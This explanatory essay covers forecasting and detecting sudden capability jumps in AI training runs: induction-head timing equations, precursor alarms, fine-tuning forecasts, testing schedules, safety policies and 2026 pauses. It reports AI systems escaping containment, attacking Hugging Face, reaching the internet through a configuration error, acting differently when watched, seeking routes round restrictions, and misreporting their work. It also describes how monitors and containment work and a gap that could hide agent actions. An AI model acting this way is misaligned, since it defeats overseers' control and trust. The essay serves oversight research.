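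The correlation between the predicted and observed number of tokens is 0.986. This overstates how precise the predictions are, because the settings vary so widely that even sizeable errors hardly reduce the correlation. The researchers trained a model three times with each of six combinations of settings, which makes the errors easier to see.

| Batch size | Context size | Steps from the equation | Average observed steps |
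| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

Several predictions are off by a quarter or more, even though the equation was fitted to data that included these combinations. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the equation to four fifths of the models and tested it on the rest, it explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation.

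The six Pythia models count as only one test of the equation on large models, because they all have the same batch and context sizes. The equation predicts that induction heads start to form in Pythia at about 0.82 billion tokens. Howe measured three sizes of Pythia and found that the induction score was still close to zero at 1.07 billion tokens but had risen sharply by the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion. The prediction therefore seems to be at least a fifth too low.

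Statistics of the training text affect whether induction heads form, but they aren't part of the equation for when. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they controlled the share of tokens that had already occurred in the passage, *f*, and how often a repeated token was followed by the same token as before, *r*. Induction heads formed when *r* was above roughly

*0.156 × f^(−0.378).*

If a tenth of the tokens are repeats, the same successor has to follow about 37 per cent of the time, but if half are repeats, about 20 per cent is enough. This makes sense because looking back at an earlier occurrence helps only if the text often repeats itself.

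No other method gives earlier warning, because a developer knows the batch and context sizes before training begins. But the equation predicts the same timing for every run with the same settings, and the researchers could fit it only because they had dozens of models in which the ability had already formed.

### An alarm from a component that forms first

Howe tried to predict the differences between runs with identical settings. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with many repeated sequences, changing only the random numbers between runs. Since induction heads depend on previous-token heads, he treated it as a warning when attention to the previous token in the first layer passed a fixed level. The event he was trying to predict occurred when repetition lowered a model's loss by at least 2 nats (equivalent to giving the correct token about 7.4 times as much probability)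 at two evaluations in a row.

The events came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The table compares how well three signals rank the 30 runs from earliest to latest event. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the order was exactly right.

| Signal | Rank correlation with the event | Median lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss below a threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |
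| Slight early gains in copying | −0.03 | – |

The previous-token head's lead ranged from 825 to 1,125 steps, with a median of about 15 per cent of the training up to the event. The loss ranks the runs just as well, but it crosses its threshold when the change is already under way, even though Howe picked that threshold with hindsight to give the loss the best chance. In at least one run it crossed 25 steps too late. Howe had planned to compare the signals by rank correlation alone, which he acknowledges was the wrong test.

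To add a margin of error, he measured how much the gap between alarm and event varied across 15 of the runs. The resulting forecast, 975 steps after the alarm give or take 150, was correct for all 15 of the other runs. Predicting step 6,525 for every run, without using the alarms, would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. The alarm therefore narrows the uncertainty considerably, but in this experiment the training settings had already determined most of the timing.

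Howe also trained 15 blocked runs, ten on text without repetition and five with only one layer. None raised an alarm.

He then fixed the rule and tested it on models he had not used to develop it. In the first blind test, the networks were wider and the text contained less repetition. All ten events fell within the predicted interval. In the second, he used a new artificial language, and nine of ten events fell within the interval. Each test also included three blocked runs, and the rule again produced no false alarms.

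### How the rule broke down

The fixed gap of 975 steps held in those tests because neither change much affected how fast the models learned. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A gap of about 2,200 steps is nearly twice the upper end of the interval Howe had set in advance.

The proportion turned out to be more stable. In 80 runs with different settings, the alarm typically came after 84.3 per cent of the training needed to reach the event, so

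*step of the event ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm.*

Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, so he ran a third blind test with a new learning rate. He predicted that each event would come 1.11 to 1.36 times as far into the run as the alarm, and all five did.

The proportional rule covers more settings, but its forecasts are much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, the original rule predicts an event between steps 6,325 and 6,625, while the proportional rule predicts one between about steps 6,100 and 7,500. The latter interval is nearly as wide as the whole spread of events in the 30 original runs.

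If the proportion held for other abilities, the amount of warning would depend on how late in a run they appeared. The alarm would typically come about nine days before an ability that appeared on day 60 of a run, but less than six minutes before one that appeared after 36 minutes. Howe leaves open whether the proportion is the same for other abilities or architectures, and can't yet explain why it has this value.

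He also designed a second language to make his own rule fail. In the original language, previous-token heads are useful only where text repeats, so they never formed in blocked runs without repetition. In the new language, the previous token helps predict the next one even without repetition. As he had predicted, previous-token heads formed in all ten blocked runs, and the alarm went off in every one.

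Howe had specified in advance a second condition, that the model must also have begun to copy repeated text slightly better. With both conditions required, none of the ten blocked runs set off the alarm. Among runs that did acquire the ability, the combined alarm ranked the events perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. But the second condition requires testing for the ability itself, and it is met only once the model already shows a trace of that ability.

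Howe studied grokking in 466 training runs. A forecaster that combined several signals predicted generalisation a median of 10,400 steps in advance, about 60 per cent of the delay before it occurred. The forecaster failed when he changed the training so that the size of the parameters no longer followed its usual course. This change disrupted the signals that had prevented false alarms. Developers regularly change their training methods, so they would have to retest an alarm each time.

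These results come from a single-author preprint and concern one ability in very small models, run on one consumer graphics card. Howe recorded his predictions in his own public repository before each test and reports many that failed, which makes the work more credible than a list of successes would. The samples are small, though. The combined alarm produced no false alarms in 33 blocked runs across all the experiments, which is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 9 per cent. Five correct intervals out of five could fairly easily occur with a true success rate of only 60 per cent.

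Publicly available models provide evidence for the order of events but not for their precise timing. Howe examined seven series of checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of OLMo, using models with up to about a billion parameters. In OLMo-2, the previous-token head had formed by 1 billion tokens, when the model could not yet copy, but the next checkpoint was at 21 billion, so the timing of changes in between is unknown. Each series also has only one run per configuration, so it cannot show whether the alarm predicts differences between runs with the same configuration.

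### Fine-tuning as an early sign in smaller models

A forecast across model sizes has to start from models that all fail at a task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024) try to predict how good a model must be to start succeeding at a task with only a few examples in its prompt. They found that weaker models can often succeed after fine-tuning on the task, and that with more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models succeed. They measure how the minimum capability needed rises as they reduce the number of examples, and can then extrapolate to the handful that fits in a prompt.

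They treat performance as flat until the pretraining loss *L* falls below a threshold *E*, after which it rises in a straight line:

*performance = floor + slope × max(E − L, 0).*

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

*E = k × (log D)^α + C.*

The researchers fit *k*, α and *C* to the results of many fine-tuning experiments. Models of different sizes perform about equally well when their pretraining loss is the same, so the researchers can use checkpoints from a single run in place of finished models of different sizes.

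Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available language models. They fitted the equations to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which performed at or near chance on four benchmarks, and compared the predictions with the performance of the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 nats of the observed ones. They then left out the better checkpoints to find how early they could have made a successful prediction.

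| Benchmark | What it tests | How far ahead, in training computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Scoring rules do not fully explain these thresholds. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the bend remains when the researchers measure the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

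If doubling effective compute adds about five points to the Epoch index and the record rises by 14 points a year, a forecast that covers a fourfold increase in compute looks eight or nine months ahead, and one that covers a twofold increase looks about four months ahead. This assumes that Snell and colleagues' method also works when a new model uses a different architecture or training method. They tested it only on transformers that differ mainly in size and amount of training text. For comparison, OpenAI has predicted performance over a thousandfold increase in compute on tasks that its models had already begun to solve.

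They also tried the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored almost zero. They predicted that a version of LLaMA 2 trained on the same kind of data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). They could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 has 70 billion. The difference in loss between 70 and 325 billion parameters is only about 0.15 nats. They count a prediction within 0.1 nats as a success, but at that scale an error of 0.1 nats could mean that the first model to succeed is several times larger or smaller than predicted.

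Nobody knows exactly why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change that further pretraining would also have caused, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. If a few hundred examples are enough to bring out a dangerous ability, anyone who can fine-tune the model may already be able to use that ability, and the developer should treat the result more as a present risk than as a forecast.

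### Abilities without a known precursor

Every forecast of when an ability will appear during a training run concerns an ability that researchers had already seen form many times. Aoyama and colleagues fitted their equation to 35 models with induction heads. Howe knew which component has to form first and had enough earlier runs to measure how long the rest takes to form. He acknowledges that most abilities that worry people have no known precursor, and that finding one requires research into how each ability works inside the network.

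If smaller models acquire a dangerous ability first, developers can study them for a precursor and watch for it in the next large run. This is easiest if takeoff is gradual, as Christiano expects. Developers would need forecasts most if an ability first appeared in the largest run anyone had tried, as the single-run view allows. Forecasts would also be least reliable then, because there would be no earlier cases from which to learn the warning signs.

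Developers also train their largest models only once, so they can't measure how the timing varies between identical runs. Howe suggests training blocked versions as well, to check for false alarms. This takes little compute with small models, but an alarm calibrated on them may fail in a large run with a different learning rate or batch size.

Fine-tuning can help forecast an ability that no model has yet shown, if people can describe the ability well enough to write examples of it. They could write examples of exploiting software flaws, for instance. Writing examples is harder for a long project that combines many skills, and Snell and colleagues expect that fine-tuning may be less effective there.

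If nobody has thought of an ability, there are no examples of it to train on and no test to define when it has appeared. General measures such as the local learning coefficient might still show that something large has changed in the network. Someone would then have to examine the checkpoint to work out what had changed, and the change might be complete by then.

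## Who sees a change, and whether they see it in time

A developer that can't forecast an ability may still detect it as it emerges by testing the model during training. Everyone else has to rely on what the developer shows them or what leaks. How early anyone notices a sudden change depends on who has access to the model and how often they test it.

### What each observer can see

| Observer | A training run | A model in internal use | A released model |
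| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Loss or reward at every step, saved checkpoints, any test it chooses to run | Full records of what the model does | The product and how customers use it |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the agreement allows, from a few checkpoints to near-employee access | Whatever the agreement allows | The product, often before its release |
| Government | Notice that a large run exists | Summaries of risk assessments, incident reports | Published documents, some voluntary tests before release |
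| Public | Almost nothing | Disclosed incidents and leaks | The product and the developer's published test results |

Access varies most among outside evaluators. In 2024, while preparing its first reasoning models, OpenAI let outside testers try snapshots from different stages of training over about six weeks. The interface returned only each snapshot's answers, so the testers couldn't look inside the network.

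Governments learn about a run mainly through paperwork. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations of training computation. The notice can arrive before the run ends, but it covers the run's size, not what the model has learned. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test some models before release, under voluntary agreements.

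According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI published a record in late 2026 of how its models' perplexity had changed over time, and proposed using perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a safety threshold. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 gives a perplexity of 7.4. The record helps outsiders compare generations of models, but perplexity, like the loss, barely changes when a model gains a rare skill.

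A few open models are the exception to all this, because anyone can download their checkpoints. The research group EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model, and the Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. Both are far below the frontier. A common estimate of training computation is

*operations = 6 × parameters × tokens.*

The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10²² operations. An OLMo model with 32 billion parameters, trained on about 6 trillion tokens, took about 1.2 × 10²⁴. California's law on frontier AI starts at 10²⁶ operations, about 4,600 times Pythia's total and nearly 90 times OLMo's. Outsiders can therefore study sudden changes closely only in models that nobody considers dangerous.

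### What the developer saves and tests

The developer's own record of a training run is also incomplete. Its software records the loss at every step, but finding out what the model could do on a particular day requires a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved around that day. In their study of induction heads, Olsson and colleagues kept 200 evenly spaced checkpoints of each small model, but only 14 or 15 of each large one, at intervals that doubled each time.

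Induction heads form between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In a run of 10 billion tokens, 50 of 200 evenly spaced checkpoints would fall inside that window. If checkpoints were saved at doubling intervals instead, about one would, which is enough to show that a change took place but not how it unfolded. Doubling intervals cover the early part of a run well but leave long gaps later, with the last two checkpoints half a run apart.

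Testing more checkpoints is much harder than storing them. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, so hourly copies over 90 days would need about 4,300 terabytes, which a company that can train such a model can afford. But that would leave 2,160 copies to test. Testers may have to fine-tune a pretraining checkpoint before it will attempt a task at all, and a task that takes a person days can also take a model many hours.

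Developers also have to choose which abilities to test for. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed three areas in which the company had mature tests: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company was still developing tests for long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, and undermining safeguards. These abilities are closer to the planning and deception that worry Soares and Yudkowsky.

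A capable model can also make test results less trustworthy. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), researchers who tested GPT-6 Astra found that it could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. The researchers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

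### Four conditions for a warning in time

For a test to warn a developer of a sudden change in time, four things have to happen:

1. A measurable signal appears before the change.
2. Someone runs a test that can detect the signal while there is still time.
3. The result arrives before people start using the changed model, and before the model can do harm by itself.
4. Somebody is able and willing to stop the run.

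If a dangerous ability forms over 1 per cent of a 90-day training run, the transition lasts 21.6 hours. A developer that tests a checkpoint every week has only a 13 per cent chance of testing during the transition. Usually one weekly test shows none of the ability and the next shows all of it. The first test of the complete ability takes place three and a half days after the transition ends on average, and seven at worst. If results take two days, the developer sees them five and a half days after the transition on average, and nine at worst.

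An earlier signal would help only if it came early enough for the testing schedule. The table gives the chance that a result arrives before the transition starts, assuming the test always recognises the signal.

| Time from signal to change | Weekly test, result after two days | Weekly test, immediate result | Daily test, result after two days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 0% | 14% | 0% |
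| 4 days | 29% | 57% | 100% |
| 7 days | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Daily tests help more than faster results when there are four days' notice of a change, but with only one day's notice they don't help unless results also come faster. Even weekly tests would be frequent enough for Howe's alarm, which typically gave nine days' notice of an ability that formed on day 60, if the alarm also worked in large models.

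A late result can matter more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. During pretraining the model only predicts text, so if nobody is using its checkpoints, a developer that learns of a dangerous ability five days late loses little except some of its safety margin. In reinforcement learning the model may run programs and use tools throughout the day, so it can use a new ability as soon as it has one. Changes may also be more abrupt at this stage.

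Developers can shorten the delay by monitoring what the model does during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. These two periods total an hour, about 5 per cent of the 21.6-hour transition. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the model.

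This kind of monitoring is fast because it doesn't depend on scheduled tests. But it detects suspicious behaviour, so it may miss a model that has gained an ability but hasn't used it. It also gives no warning before the change, and relies on the model staying contained until staff respond.

### Tests at fixed steps of computation

Early company rules scheduled tests by growth in computation. In 2023 OpenAI planned to test for dangerous abilities at least every time effective compute doubled, and Anthropic every time it grew fourfold. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. Anthropic also required tests every three months, and Google DeepMind aimed to test after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

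Suppose a developer trains a model at a constant rate over 90 days, using ten times the effective compute of its predecessor. The run passes the predecessor's total on day 9. If the developer counts from there, the rules lead to these tests before the run ends.

| Growth in effective compute between tests | Days on which a test falls |
| --- | --- |
| 2 times | 18, 36 and 72 |
| 4 times | 36 |
| 6 times | 54 |

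Even the strictest rule leaves a gap of 36 days. Commentators at the time used in-context learning to argue that Anthropic's interval was too wide. Most of that ability forms while the amount of text the model has trained on doubles, so the whole change can fit between two tests that are a factor of four apart. Testing at every doubling would catch a change of that length, but would usually miss an ability that formed in one day late in the run, when effective compute grows by less than 2 per cent a day.

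These intervals suited gradual progress, which tends to follow the logarithm of computation. Developers could also plan the intervals in advance and check that they had followed the plan. But a fixed ratio puts the longest gaps at the end of a run, when the model is most capable.

### Current rules

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that company policies typically provide for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. OpenAI likewise says in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it runs evaluations throughout training. The documents differ in what triggers an assessment and in how they treat models that only the developer's staff use.

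| Document | Main trigger for an assessment | Treatment of models before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (2026) | Regular Risk Reports, every three to six months | Reports can cover models in internal use |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (2025) | A model reaches a High or Critical level of ability | Critical ability requires safeguards during development |
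| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (2025) | Early-warning tests for critical capability levels | Safety reviews extend to some large internal deployments |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Points that the developer defines, such as an amount of computation | Lighter tests during development, full assessment before sale in the EU |
| California's law (in force since 2026) | Release of a new frontier model | Regular summaries of risks from internal use go to the state |

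Anthropic's policy has moved far from a fixed testing schedule within each run. A 90-day run could begin and end between two Risk Reports. The company can still test as often as it likes, but the reports are too infrequent to warn anyone about a change that takes a day. In version 3 of the policy, Anthropic also dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

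OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with High ability, and also during development if the ability is Critical. The thresholds are high, since the framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The rule for Critical models applies only once OpenAI knows it has one. If the ability forms abruptly mid-run, the model will have it for some time before the safeguards are required. 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

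The legal duties mostly concern disclosure. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives the state a way to learn what a company has left out. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. None of these laws specifies how often a developer must test a model during training, and the EU code leaves that choice to the developer.

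Companies have some freedom in how they meet these duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California's law and the EU's, applies its risk assessments to released models. It applies them to internal models only in some cases, when the risk is that a model gets round human oversight. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance document for California. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that having a separate document lets a company submit one to satisfy the law and follow another "for real".

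### A safety case for a model that is still changing

In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. OpenAI treats full safety cases for AI as an aspiration, because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of ability makes them hard to write.

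The proposed guidelines include several measures that would help with a sudden change. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that developers would track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. They would also use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their own containment systems, to find weaknesses before the model in training does. Serious alerts could pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

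Moving the safety case to the start of a run means the developer is arguing about a model that doesn't exist yet, and evidence from today's checkpoint may not apply next week. Renewing the case every month may not be enough, because a new ability could form the day after a renewal. A safer approach is to base the case on containment that would hold even if the model became much more capable than expected, and to set a capability limit beyond which the case no longer applies. The developer then needs to test often enough to know when the model passes that limit.

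Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* against relying on safety cases at all for now. He argues that rules letting a company deploy a model only if outside auditors accept its safety case may act too late, because the company can create dangers before deployment, for example by making discoveries that others steal. He also thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while under heavy pressure to let companies continue. OpenAI's proposal partly answers the objection about timing because it applies before deployment, but it doesn't show how to make a convincing safety case.

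### What prompted the pauses of 2026

Several companies held back training or releases in 2026, but none did so because of a forecast that a particular ability would appear at a particular point in a run.

| What the company held back | What prompted it |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks in the summer | A security incident in July, and early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities |
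| OpenAI's training of its most capable models, for 11 days in September | An incident during training, flagged by monitoring |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests before release |
| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks from November | A decision to improve security and alignment first |

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Around the same time, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In the meantime, it trained smaller models to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked, and used these runs to decide whether the large one was safe to start. This was the closest thing to a forecast that year, but OpenAI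 didn't predict a date or a specific ability.

Internal use had also revealed problems that tests before deployment had missed. In July, OpenAI reported on a model that could work towards a goal for long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. OpenAI paused access to the model. Running tests more often is unlikely to reveal what a model does after a day if each test ends after an hour.

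The September incident is the best available check on the four conditions because it happened inside a training run. A research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training of its most capable models more widely.

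Somebody was watching, and somebody was able to stop the run. But OpenAI had no warning before the event, and the model had already reached the internet when the alert came. The alert limited the damage, provided that 18 minutes was too short for the model to do anything serious. There is also no evidence that the model had just gone through a sudden transition. It may have had the ability for weeks before it had an opportunity to use it.

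OpenAI also tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the records of the July attack. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after the attack and knew what to look for. The interval was also long because the agents still needed to take many steps, and a more capable model might need fewer.

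GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of scheduled testing working. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was dishonest about what it had and hadn't done more often than GPT-6 Astra. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI discovered this before customers could use the model, so it cancelled the release.

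But the tests compared one finished candidate with its predecessor, so they detected a generation jump, in behaviour if not in ability. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, which suggests the company blames that stage rather than pretraining. Only OpenAI has the checkpoints that could show more precisely when the change happened.

### After the September pause

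OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had used teams of agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and in some cases reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

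The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden many of an agent's actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. When a monitor has such a gap, people who receive no alert can't tell whether nothing went wrong or the monitor missed it.

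In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page. It also released GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1. The next day it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move between stages. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. During research it relies mainly on containment, because it can't yet be confident that a model in training is aligned.

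This arrangement handles a sudden change better than a single review before release would. If an ability appears unexpectedly in training, the model is at least supposed to be in a sealed environment, and the review before internal deployment gives staff a chance to find the ability. A sudden change during the research stage can still go unnoticed until that review.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, that Anthropic would extend it if its security and alignment progress was unsatisfactory, and that the company had also paused new frontier releases until it could better detect misuse. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. A company that waits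 for better evidence may fall behind one that doesn't, which makes the fourth condition harder to meet.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could narrow the gap between what a developer knows and what everyone else knows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised in September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the evaluators would examine the training process as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge.

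Anthropic has gone further towards keeping the promise. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* gives the details. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their conclusions without permission. Anthropic can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can then say publicly whether it thought the removal was justified.

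Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

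On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He later came to a similar view of the whole industry, and thinks companies limit access partly because full access would expose their intellectual property.

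Even with good access, evaluators are unlikely to be able to warn of a change that takes 21.6 hours before it is over. Six people can't follow every run, and publishing a careful assessment takes weeks or, as with METR's study of the pace of Anthropic's research, months. Evaluators can do a good job of checking the developer's own warning system, by finding out how often the developer tests, what its monitors miss and whether anybody has overruled a warning. For example, METR and Redwood found weaknesses at OpenAI. Evaluators have no authority to stop a run, but the threat of a critical report may make a company more willing to stop one.

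### Waiting before a new model goes to work

A compulsory wait after training would give slow tests time to finish. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants the US Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his other proposals include risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, and government power to block unsafe models. That power would let someone outside the company meet the fourth condition.

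annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes applying a wait to every checkpoint. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact parameters, and nobody could use that checkpoint internally except for safety tests until a fixed number of days had passed. The auditor could later confirm that the model in use was the one that had waited, without ever receiving the parameters. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. It would apply once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.

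Suppose that in the 90-day run the ability forms on day 60 and the developer saves a checkpoint on day 62. If staff must wait ten days before using a checkpoint, they can't use this one until day 72. A weekly test that returns results in two days would reveal the ability by day 70 at the latest. Without the wait, staff could start using the checkpoint before that result arrived.

Training would continue during those ten days, so the wait wouldn't restrict what a model does inside its own training environment, where OpenAI's September incident began. annawang considered blocking training too, but thought developers would then take fewer checkpoints for testing, and that improvements in methods would accumulate and all take effect at once when training resumed.
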